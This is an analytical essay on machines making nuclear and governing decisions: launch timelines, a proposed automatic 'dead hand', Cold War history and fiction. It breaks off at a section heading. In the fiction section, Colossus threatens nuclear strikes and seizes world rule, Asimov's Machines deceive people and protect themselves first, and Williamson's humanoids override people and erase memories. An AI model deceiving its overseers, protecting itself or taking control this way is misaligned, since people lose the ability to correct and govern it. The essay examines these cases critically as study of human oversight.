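# The logical machine as ruler: infallible computers and human error in fiction and defence policy

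## The argument for letting a machine decide

Since the early Cold War, engineers, strategists and novelists have returned to the idea that machines should make some decisions instead of people, because machines do not tire, panic or contradict themselves. They have mostly had in mind the decision whether to fire nuclear weapons. If a warning system reports incoming missiles, a national leader has minutes to judge whether the report is true and whether to retaliate. A mistake either way could kill millions of people.

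The American procedure leaves little time for a decision. The president alone can order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Bruce Blair (2019) reconstructed the sequence for the 30-minute case in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. A satellite detects the missile's hot plume about a minute after launch. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must rate their confidence that the threat is real as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, officers have the president on the line by about the ninth minute. The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, then takes roughly one minute to describe the threat and the possible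 responses. The president has until about the seventeenth minute to choose. American land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute 22, some five minutes before the first Russian warheads land.

That gives the president around seven minutes to deliberate. Blair was an outside expert, and the Congressional Research Service attributes its own figure of under ten minutes to "some analysts". Both figures are estimates, since no president has ever had to complete the process. Blair also held that nobody can reverse the order once it has gone out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces.

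### Why the deadline exists

The deadline comes from how nuclear states practise deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The attacker will expect it only if the victim's weapons, and the means of ordering their use, seem likely to survive the first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Strategists call this a second-strike capability.

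A state can try to secure its second strike by riding out the attack and answering with whatever survives, such as missiles on submarines at sea. It can also launch on warning, firing when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed, so that the incoming missiles hit empty silos. According to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), launch on warning requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and a rapid launch by commanders in the field. If any of these comes too late, the state can no longer launch before the warheads land.

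The United States can launch its nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands or wait until after. Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, that American forces can withstand an initial attack and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that a president need not rely on launching before impact. Waiting gives more time to recognise a false alarm, but if the attack is real, nuclear weapons explode on American soil before the president responds. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed response.

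People have worried about the deadline for decades, including some inside government. According to a critique from the Carter administration, released by the National Security Archive (2019), a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to. Four decades later Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time, which led to Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

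Everything the president knows in those minutes comes through early warning: satellites that sense the heat of a launch, and ground radars that pick up the missiles in mid-flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject explains that the United States looks for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A fault that causes a false reading from an infrared sensor should not also cause one from a radar. These sensors are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system. The argument over machines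 is about decision-making, one of the five functions they list, alongside monitoring the situation, planning, directing the forces and managing them.

### Four roles for a machine

A machine can inform people by reporting what the sensors have picked up and how likely it is to be a missile. It can advise by recommending a response that a person then accepts or rejects. It can decide under a veto, where the response goes ahead unless somebody stops it, or decide with no veto. Delegation, meaning giving a machine the power to decide, starts when the machine's choice takes effect without anyone's approval. Only the arrangement with no veto is machine rule, in which a machine's decisions bind people and no person can overrule them. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* has this power.

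Military writers draw similar distinctions according to a person's place in a "loop" of detection and action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the machine can only inform and advise. With a human on the loop, a person can stop the action but need not approve it. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) sets out the same three positions. The US Defense Department defines the last a little more loosely. Its directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2024), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon that needs no intervention might still allow it, and that difference is decisive for machine rule.

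Machines have informed nuclear commanders for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a newer tool that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the North American air defence command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, and suggests that AI could also spot a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its readings for an attack. Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that judging whether the launch is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation.

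The clearest recent proposal to go further comes from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, deterrence specialists with long experience of the Defense Department's nuclear work. They proposed the system in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) and refined it in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). (A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed or cut off the leadership.) In peacetime, a new president would work with advisers through a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. The system would then run in either manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, it would detect an attack and recommend to the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect the attack, match it to the closest option and authorise the response itself.

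Lowther and McGiffin are only partly right that this withholds decision-making authority from the AI. The president has already chosen, as they argue, but in automatic mode the machine decides whether an attack is under way and which of the president's scenarios it resembles. Several algorithms of different design must agree on each assessment, and a person steps in if they disagree. If the algorithms agree, the article describes no step at which anyone could still call off the response.

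No government has announced a plan to put a machine in charge. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The main nuclear powers have all affirmed the principle of human control, so machine rule would require them to change policy.

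### The seven premises

This section combines arguments from defence writing, political philosophy and fiction, because no single author makes the whole case.

1. Human decision-makers make errors that could be catastrophic. They are tired, frightened or badly informed, and in a nuclear crisis they are also hurried.
2. A machine can be built that does not err, or errs far less.
3. The right decision follows by logic from the facts and a given goal. Once the sensors have supplied the facts and people have supplied the goal, what remains is calculation.
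4. In defence, a response that is instant and cannot be called off deters best. An attacker who knows that retaliation is automatic cannot hope that the victim will hesitate.
5. Keeping a person in charge of the machine forfeits the gain. The person is slower than the machine, and a person who overrules it brings back the errors it was there to remove.
6. Whoever decides better is entitled to decide.
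7. A mistaken handover could be corrected, or would never need correcting.

Lowther and McGiffin draw on several of these arguments. They point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and so would face the real event without practice. They credit AI with weighing alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". In their table of prepared responses, they assume that a decision made in advance can fit the attack that comes. They would also have the president tell an adversary during a crisis that the system is now on automatic, in the hope that the announcement itself brings restraint. But they do not argue for rule by machines. They oppose using a general artificial intelligence, they leave the choice of responses to an elected president, and in 2019 they wrote that AI "is no panacea" and that its failures are numerous.

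The premises about human error, machine accuracy and the power of logic together support giving the president a very good adviser, and a person can accept all three without letting a machine decide. The argument for a machine that decides also needs either the claim about deterrence or the claim that human supervision spoils the result. A machine no more accurate than a president might still deter better, because an enemy could not expect it to waver. The claim about entitlement derives a right to bind other people from a fact about competence. The last premise concerns the risk of the whole venture, since somebody has to be able to undo the handover if the other six premises turn out to be false.

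### An infallible machine or a better one

The second premise has a strong version and a modest one. In the strong version, the machine is infallible. If that were true, much of the rest of the argument would follow, because a veto could only stop correct decisions and nobody would need a way to return control to people. In the modest version, the machine makes mistakes, but fewer or less harmful ones than people make. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, disputed a claim of the modest kind when he said that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). He was speaking of weapons in general, and he allowed that such weapons may prove critical for national defence. An objection based on reliability can cease to apply as the machines improve.

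Testing the modest version requires comparing the machine with human decision-makers on two separate kinds of error. Cortino and Murphy explain what American planners call the "always/never" requirement, under which the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and must never launch without one or by accident. The president's decision carries a similar pair of risks, since the president might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false warning. The Carnegie Endowment paper calls both risks unacceptable.

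The comparison can be written down. Let p be the chance that a given warning is true. Let f be the chance that the decision-maker launches on a false warning, and m the chance that the decision-maker fails to answer a true one. Let F and M stand for the harm that each of these errors does. The expected harm from error, per warning, is then

(1 − p) × f × F + p × m × M

and the modest version holds if this sum is smaller for the machine than for the people it would replace.

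Counting errors is not enough to compare people with a machine, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one warning in a thousand is true. People launch on 1 in 10,000 false warnings and fail to answer 30 per cent of true ones. The machine launches on 2 in 10,000 false warnings and fails to answer 1 per cent of true ones. Over a million warnings, people would make about 400 errors and the machine about 210, but the machine would start about 200 wars by mistake and people about 100. The machine would also miss 290 fewer true warnings, so it is better only if F, the harm of a launch on a false warning, is less than 2.9 times M, the harm of a missed response.

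The harm from a missed response depends in turn on a state's forces. If its submarines would survive, a president who lets the deadline pass loses some silos but can still retaliate later. If the attack could destroy the whole command system, the missed minutes might have been the only chance to retaliate.

The fair comparison is between the machine and a president who has the same machine as an adviser. An unaided president would be an easier standard to beat, but nobody proposes that arrangement. This comparison also tests the claim about human supervision. The formula leaves out deterrence, because it takes p as fixed. If an automatic response made real attacks rarer, the lives saved in wars that never started would count in the machine's favour, and could outweigh some additional mistakes.

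None of these quantities is easy to estimate, and m is the hardest. No state has ever received a true warning of a nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how often a president would fail to answer one. The machine has no record of answering one either. Lowther and McGiffin observe that the program that mastered the board game Go learned by an iterative process, and that nuclear conflict offers no such process.

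## Where the idea came from: governing machines from 1948 to the missile-defence debate of the 1980s

The hope of settling disputes by calculation is much older than the computer. In papers from around 1680, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a language in which each simple concept would have its own number, and each compound concept would have the product of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning a rational animal, is 6. Anyone can then confirm that all humans are animals by checking that 6 is divisible by 2. Leibniz thought that two philosophers with such a language would have no more reason to quarrel than two accountants, because they could pick up their pens and calculate who was right. He never finished the language, since it needed a complete list of simple concepts, which nobody has managed to draw up.

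The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, with his book *Cybernetics* (1948), and chose Leibniz as its patron saint. During the Second World War he had worked on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a pilot would fly next, and he came to think that the same mathematics described both nerves and circuits.

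### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, two months after it came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that there were hardly any computers at the time, and none in France. Dubarle used the book, and probably a few French magazine articles, to define a family of machines that gather data, work through a set problem and, if necessary, carry out the solution. His examples included a reading aid for the blind, a postal bank, a chess player and the anti-aircraft predictor. He noted that such machines could produce decisions as well as knowledge.

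The activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted the review in *Règne machinal* (2021). In the review, Dubarle argued that a machine might collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out how things would probably develop. Human affairs could be predicted only as probabilities, but so could the path of a pilot under fire, and the gun predictor handled that. The chess machine showed that a machine could also pick the most favourable move, at least within limits. Dubarle treated government as a game in John von Neumann's mathematical sense, though one with incomplete rules. A machine that could forecast and choose could play this game too. He called it the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, and imagined it handling all the political decisions of a state, or of a single government for the planet.

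The state that owned the machine would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the others. Anyone who played against it would have to cooperate with the plan or face almost immediate ruin. Dubarle stressed that this would require no outside violence. People might keep every legal right to defy the machine, but using that right would ruin them, so in practice the machine would come close to ruling them.

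Dubarle doubted that the scheme would work soon. People react to the results of the game, so its rules change during play. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He thought the predictions could stay stable only if most people were either unaware of what was going on, so that skilled players could exploit them, or willing to leave decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only way to achieve the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He suggested that the engineers recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

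Triclot reads Dubarle's article as a product of French engineering as well as a warning. Louis Couffignal, who led the country's main computer project, modelled his machine on an office of human calculators with a division of labour, so it was natural in France to see the computer as a tool of administration. Couffignal's project failed and ended in 1952. By then Dubarle had toned down his prediction, writing in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

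### Wiener's answer

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted most of Dubarle's argument in a loose translation. In Wiener's English, the machine makes up for the inadequacy of "the brain" in dealing with politics. Dubarle's French refers to the inadequacy of the heads and customary institutions of politics, which reads more like a complaint about governments than about the human mind. The difference matters for the premise about human error because better institutions might correct a government's failings without any machine.

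Wiener feared that one group would use governing machines to increase its control over everyone else. He also thought that political leaders could do much the same harm without a machine, by governing through techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because he thought it "far too crude and imperfect" for that, and in particular unable to account for the enormous range of things that people might do.

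Wiener believed that a sort of governing machine had already begun to form on both sides of the Cold War, made up of people who formed policy by a mechanical technique. Government agencies were applying von Neumann's theory of games to war and propaganda, and he saw signs that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move. Wiener called this an imminent danger.

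Wiener's confidence that machines were too crude to dominate anyone was based on the machines of around 1950, and it has dated badly. His worry about their owners still applies, since a more capable machine gives its owners more control. He also worried about handing decisions to machines, which is a risk even if the owners mean well. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn may reach decisions that its makers would never have made or accepted. Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", meaning the ability to decide what their purposes should be. In 1960 he returned to the problem of giving machines the wrong goal.

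Even so, Wiener approved of automatic decisions in some dangerous places. He wrote that in a chemical works or a plant that handles nuclear materials, people should plan for possible emergencies instead of leaving them to the "excited judgment of somebody on the spot". They could then record the policy on a control tape, which the machine would follow according to its instrument readings. He compared this to a railway's interlocking signals. This is close to the best argument for a prepared nuclear response. But an engineer knows roughly what can go wrong in an oil refinery, whereas a nuclear adversary might change its behaviour to defeat the prepared response.

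### SAGE and the operators

The US Air Force built the first large computer network for air defence, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed it, IBM built the computers, and the first of more than twenty direction centres opened in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a centre, where a computer combined them into tracks showing each aircraft's position, speed and heading, and displayed the tracks on screens. An operator could point a light-sensitive "gun" at a track to call up more information or instruct the computer. After operators chose an interceptor, the computer calculated its course and could send steering commands directly to the aircraft's autopilot.

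People still made the decisions about force in SAGE. Operators judged whether an unidentified track was hostile, partly by checking it against filed flight plans, and officers chose which weapons to assign and whether to attack. The system gave them information and advice and then carried out their choices, which is why its designers put "semi-automatic" in the name.

Some of the weapons that SAGE directed carried nuclear warheads, and presidents had already, cautiously, delegated part of the decision to use such weapons to human officers. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, a 1964 White House memorandum explained that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president, but only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. Presidents Eisenhower and Johnson both worried that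 wider authority might lead a commander to start a nuclear war too hastily.

SAGE's division of labour depended on the hours bombers took to arrive from the Soviet Union, which gave a person time to look at a screen, ask questions and change a decision. By the time the network was complete in the early 1960s, the main threat came from ballistic missiles, which left far less time and which SAGE could not stop.

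### Why strategists distrusted judgement

The case for calculation also had supporters at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute in California. Erickson, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, describe the ideal that RAND and similar institutions pursued. Earlier philosophers had understood reason to include judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and when to depart from a rule. Many Cold War social scientists wanted rationality to consist of explicit rules that would give the same answer whoever applied them. The person applying the rules would not need to be wise or even attentive, so a computer could apply them at least as well.

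Strategists wanted this partly because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so a general's experience was of limited use. The economist Alain Enthoven, who moved from RAND to the Pentagon, is supposed to have told an Air Force general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Officers' advice also tended to favour their own service's budget, whereas an explicit calculation at least let other people check the assumptions. Strategists also feared that leaders in a crisis would be angry, exhausted or prone to wishful thinking just when a mistake would do the most harm.

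A small invented example shows what the theory of games could offer. A defender has one missile battery and two sites to protect. The first site is worth 2 and the second is worth 1, and the battery always saves the site it guards. If the defender guards the first site with probability q, the average loss is 2 × (1 − q) when the enemy attacks the first site and q when it attacks the second. These are equal when q is 2/3, so the defender should roll a die and guard the first site on any number from one to four. The average loss is then 2/3 whichever site the enemy attacks, and no other q guarantees a lower one.

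Few commanders would find this answer by instinct, and one who habitually guarded the more valuable site would lose the other every time. A machine can find the answer and follow it without falling into habits. But someone first had to judge how much each site was worth, which gave the numbers 2 and 1, and assume that the enemy wanted to do as much damage as possible.

RAND's own experiments showed how far people could depart from the theory. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play 100 rounds of a game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Under the theory, both should refuse every time. The two players both cooperated in 60 rounds and earned more than they would have by following the theory. The mathematician John Nash, whose solution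 the experiment tested, objected that the rounds formed one long game in which the players could adjust to each other.

RAND's analysts mostly used such calculations to advise officials, and few wanted a machine to make the decisions. Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that would retaliate automatically, but largely to criticise it. Still, if rationality means applying fixed rules, it is hard to explain what a person adds once the rules are complete.

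### Missile defence and the missing minutes

By 1980 this way of thinking was familiar enough outside defence for Lucien Kalfon, a French civil servant, to attack it in *Le Monde*. His essay, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted alongside Dubarle's review, described governing machines as logical machines that in theory cannot make mistakes. He objected that real machines break down and wear out, and that people still devise the questions. His examples came from the 120,000 computerised files then in use in France. American military plans soon raised the same issue, with far less time to deal with it.

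In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme to develop faster computers and artificial intelligence. Its three military applications were a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a "battle management" system to help commanders follow events and compare plans. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, these applications were partly meant to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to release the technology and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Washington would not pay for that, and wanted projects of obvious value to the armed services.

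The battle management system was advisory. But in the programme's published plan of October 1983, DARPA also discussed defence against nuclear missiles, which it expected to require such speed that the military would have to rely almost completely on automatic systems. Yet in the same passage it acknowledged that the factors affecting such decisions would be complex and unpredictable, so it was unsure that rules would be adequate.

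President Ronald Reagan had proposed such a defence in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. The idea had received little scrutiny. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes a White House science panel's recommendations as lukewarm, and according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, the secretaries of defence and state did not learn the full plan until the middle of that month. Senator Edward Kennedy nicknamed it "Star Wars" the day after the speech. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in the spring of 1984, according to History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars*.

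SDI's planners especially wanted to hit missiles during the boost phase, while the engines were still burning. The flame makes a missile easy to find then, and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit can destroy several warheads. The boost phase of a Soviet missile lasted about three to five minutes. On Blair's timetable for a launch decision, officers get the president on the line in about the ninth minute, so a defence that waited for the president's approval would miss the boost phase.

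At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, senators asked officials what missile defence would mean for the president's role. Press accounts give the main exchanges. Cooper acknowledged that a computer might have to decide to fire at missiles in the boost phase. Senator Paul Tsongas joked that the robot R2-D2 should run for president, and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was no longer part of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he had not told him. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether a mistake could provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. When he suggested that the president might make the mistake, Cooper interrupted to say that the technology might prevent that. Biden said this had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme.

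Cooper's suggestion was the strong version of the claim about machines, in which they make no errors, and he had offered no evidence for it. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel the following year because he did not believe that anyone could make the software trustworthy. But the case for automatic defence did not depend on eliminating error. Firing an interceptor at a false target does far less direct harm than firing a nuclear missile at a city. In the earlier comparison, this makes F, the harm of acting on a false warning, much smaller, so a machine with a fairly high rate of false alarms might still be worth having. Biden's question was about the indirect harm. If the Soviet Union took the defensive fire for the start of an attack, F could be as large as in the nuclear case.

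### Johnson's lawsuit

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, tried to get a court to rule on the nuclear case itself. He sued the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, with backing from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which also campaigned against SDI. Severo Ornstein and other computer researchers had started the group in 1981, according to the newspaper Metro Silicon Valley. A district court dismissed the suit in July 1984, and Johnson appealed.

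In the appeal hearing, transcribed as *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985), Johnson objected to any launch-on-warning procedures that could take effect before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that launching in peacetime would take away Congress's power to declare war, and would also delegate the president's power to wage war to a computer, leaving the president no discretion. She accepted that Congress could cure the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second. She also confirmed that Johnson had no objection to interceptors, so his case did not cover the kind of machine decision discussed at the Senate hearing.

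The government's lawyer, John Penrose, told the judges that the issue was whether courts should consider launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that the constitution left military and diplomatic matters to Congress and the president, and that Congress had approved any launch-on-warning capability by paying for it. One judge answered that appropriating money does not amount to approval.

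The judges found merit in both sides' arguments. One restated Johnson's theory more sharply than his lawyer had, saying that if a computer will decide whether to strike, then deciding to install the system already means deciding to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions. Another suggested that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent. Penrose agreed, having just described a missile fired from a submarine off Washington that would land in three minutes.

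In November 1985 the court upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions (Los Angeles Times, *The State*, 1985). The lower court had instead dismissed the case because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. The appeal therefore ended without a ruling on whether a president may delegate the launch decision to a computer.

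Johnson would have found this point hard to win even if the court had reached it. Launch on warning still requires the president's order under the procedure Blair describes. Johnson would have had to prove that the government intended to launch without that order, or persuade the court that a decision made in a few minutes, on evidence that only computers have processed, is not really the president's own.

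Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand repeats several of these older ideas. Their list of responses chosen in peacetime applies the idea of Wiener's control tape to a different emergency, and their main reason for an automatic mode is the shortage of time that Cooper described to the Senate. They also share the appeal judge's hope that the mere existence of the system would deter an attack.

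## Machine rulers in fiction

Strategists and engineers argued about whether anyone could build a machine fit to decide. Novelists and screenwriters could assume that such a machine existed and work out what would happen next, so their stories can serve as thought experiments. In each story, the machine has an instruction, the author treats some of the seven premises as true, and the trouble starts with a premise that the builders took for granted.

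### Colossus

D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, and Universal Pictures released Joseph Sargent's film of it in 1970. The novel is set some decades in the future, in a United States of North America, and the film is set in roughly its own time. In both, the scientist Charles Forbin has built a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the country's nuclear weapons.

The government presents the handover as a cure for human error. In the novel, the president announces that the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine" since that morning (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967). The film gives fuller reasons, which an Australian air force officer reproduces in a review of *Colossus* (Spencer, 2019). The computer can take in more knowledge than the greatest genius who ever lived and, "even more important than that, it has no emotions". It cannot act in a fit of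 temper, or at all unless there is a threat. Forbin has protected it from enemies with its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation, which also keep out everyone on his own side. In the novel he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president is glad to be rid of the burden.

In the film, Colossus's first message is that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a computer called Guardian for the same purpose. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but didn't know what it was. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and the president agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus within an hour and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow. The two leaders, afraid that the machines are trading secrets, cut the link.

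Both computers demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. In the novel, the machines will not shoot the missiles down until the leaders restore the link. The leaders give in and the machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the other one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that Soviet technicians were trying to reconnect Guardian but ran out of time, so the people in Siberia died because of a delay rather than a refusal.

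The machines then order the killing of Guardian's creator and put Forbin under constant watch. He pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, because the computer allows them privacy in bed. Through her, he and his team plan to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, Colossus could at first launch missiles but not aim them. Now it tells both governments to aim them at the countries it does not yet control, and they comply, partly because the work gives them a chance to disarm the missiles faster. Colossus has been watching the sabotage. In the film, it detonates two missiles, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In the novel, it sets off a warhead the conspirators have tampered with and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

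It then addresses the world under the name World Control. In the film it says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." It offers people a peace of plenty if they obey, or the peace of the dead if they do not. It also orders a larger computer complex and will evict the inhabitants of the Isle of Wight in the novel, or Crete in the film, to make room for it. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it. In the film he answers "Never!", and the novel adds a last, doubtful "Never?".

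The University of Sydney's *Colossus 1970* (2022) compares Colossus's offer to the philosophy of Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should accept an absolute ruler to escape violent death. Hobbes also thought that a promise of obedience is binding even if made out of fear. On that view, Colossus would have a claim to rule as soon as people gave in, and it would not need to be wise.

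Colossus does not malfunction. It controls both states' arsenals, so they can no longer fight each other, which is the purpose given in the speech. But it was also supposed to defend the United States, and it ends up using nuclear weapons against Americans. Its builders had treated these two goals as one, because preventing war seemed the surest way to defend the country in a world of rival states. Once the machine can threaten both sides, it can prevent war without defending the country.

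Jones grants nearly everything a supporter of delegation could ask for. The humans are frightened and badly informed, and the machine always outthinks them. He also grants the premise about deterrence but turns it against the builders, since the governments obey Colossus because nobody expects it to hesitate.

Colossus is also hard to condemn by counting the dead. Sci-fi Interfaces puts the number of people killed in past wars at between 150 million and 1 billion, and remarks that a machine thinking purely in numbers would consider ending war well worth a million deaths. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Colossus kills 1 million people and prevents a nuclear war that would have killed 500 million. It saves lives on average if the chance of that war without Colossus was more than 1 in 500, and many people in the 1960s would have put the chance far higher.

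One reply to this sum comes from the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, which describes the film's subtext as a preference for being human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, over surrendering autonomy to machines. That gives self-government a value which the sum leaves out, though it does not say how much. Sci-fi Interfaces replies instead that people got through the Cold War without such a ruler, by diplomacy, public education and some luck. This is true, but it tells us little about how large the risk was, because survival can be likely even when the risk is large.

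The premise about correcting a mistaken handover clearly fails. Spencer traces this to the builders' belief that the design was perfect and would never need governing, fixing or upgrading, which is the strong version of the claim about machines.

Jones became less hostile to his machine over two sequels. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), most people tolerate its rule much as they would a harsh god's. In a passage reproduced on BingeBooks' page for the novel, a region whose births exceed the quota must hand over an equal number of old, incurably ill or insane people "for disposal". According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, by the end of *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) Colossus is to remain humanity's guardian only until people learn enough to guard themselves.

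### Asimov's Machines and Williamson's humanoids

Isaac Asimov had imagined a much gentler arrangement in "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950. In 2052 four great computers, the Machines, manage the economies of the Earth's four regions. Like all Asimov's robots, they must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. War and unemployment have disappeared. But Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns of small inefficiencies that the Machines should not have allowed. He notices that the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and suspects them of disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the system. He proposes to suppress the Society.

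Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells Byerley that he does not need to act. The Machines expect some managers to disobey and allow for it in their next instructions. The Machines' errors are deliberate, and make their opponents lose just enough money and influence to become harmless. The Machines have extended their rule against harming people to cover humanity as a whole, and since humanity now depends on them, they protect themselves first. They keep this secret because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that people never controlled their future, because economic and other forces they did not understand had always decided it.

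Asimov's Machines officially only advise, and any manager may ignore them, so by the definitions at the start of this argument nobody has delegated anything. But a veto has no effect if the adviser can predict who will use it and plan around them. Two years before Asimov's story, Dubarle had described a governing machine that people could legally defy, though they would be ruined if they did. Asimov's Machines hardly need to ruin anyone, and most people never find out that they have lost to them.

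If Calvin is right, every premise holds and the result is good, but nobody could find out if she were wrong and the handover had been a mistake. She takes the inefficiencies as signs of a deeper plan, although a Machine that had begun to fail would produce them too. Once people explain every apparent error as deliberate, no observation can count against the Machines.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines that harm the people they devotedly serve. An inventor called Sledge has seen his planet destroyed in a war fought with weapons based on his own discovery. To prevent another war, he builds the humanoids, robots with the directive "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They arrive in an American town and offer free service. Then they stop people from driving, using sharp tools or playing rough games. A girl gives up the violin because the humanoids play it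 better. The humanoids operate on the brain of anyone who remains unhappy.

Sledge's directive requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them, but it does not rank these duties, and the humanoids put guarding first. Almost anything a person does carries some risk, so a rule with no minimum for the risks it must prevent forbids almost everything. The humanoids apply the rule without error. In Williamson's story, the right decision does not follow by logic from the facts and a goal, because the inventor's goal leaves out most of what people want from life. This is an early case of what researchers now call goal misspecification. Sledge also protected the robots against interference because he did not trust other people with them. When he tries to destroy them, he fails, and they remove the memory that made him try.

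### Star Trek, WarGames and Golem XIV

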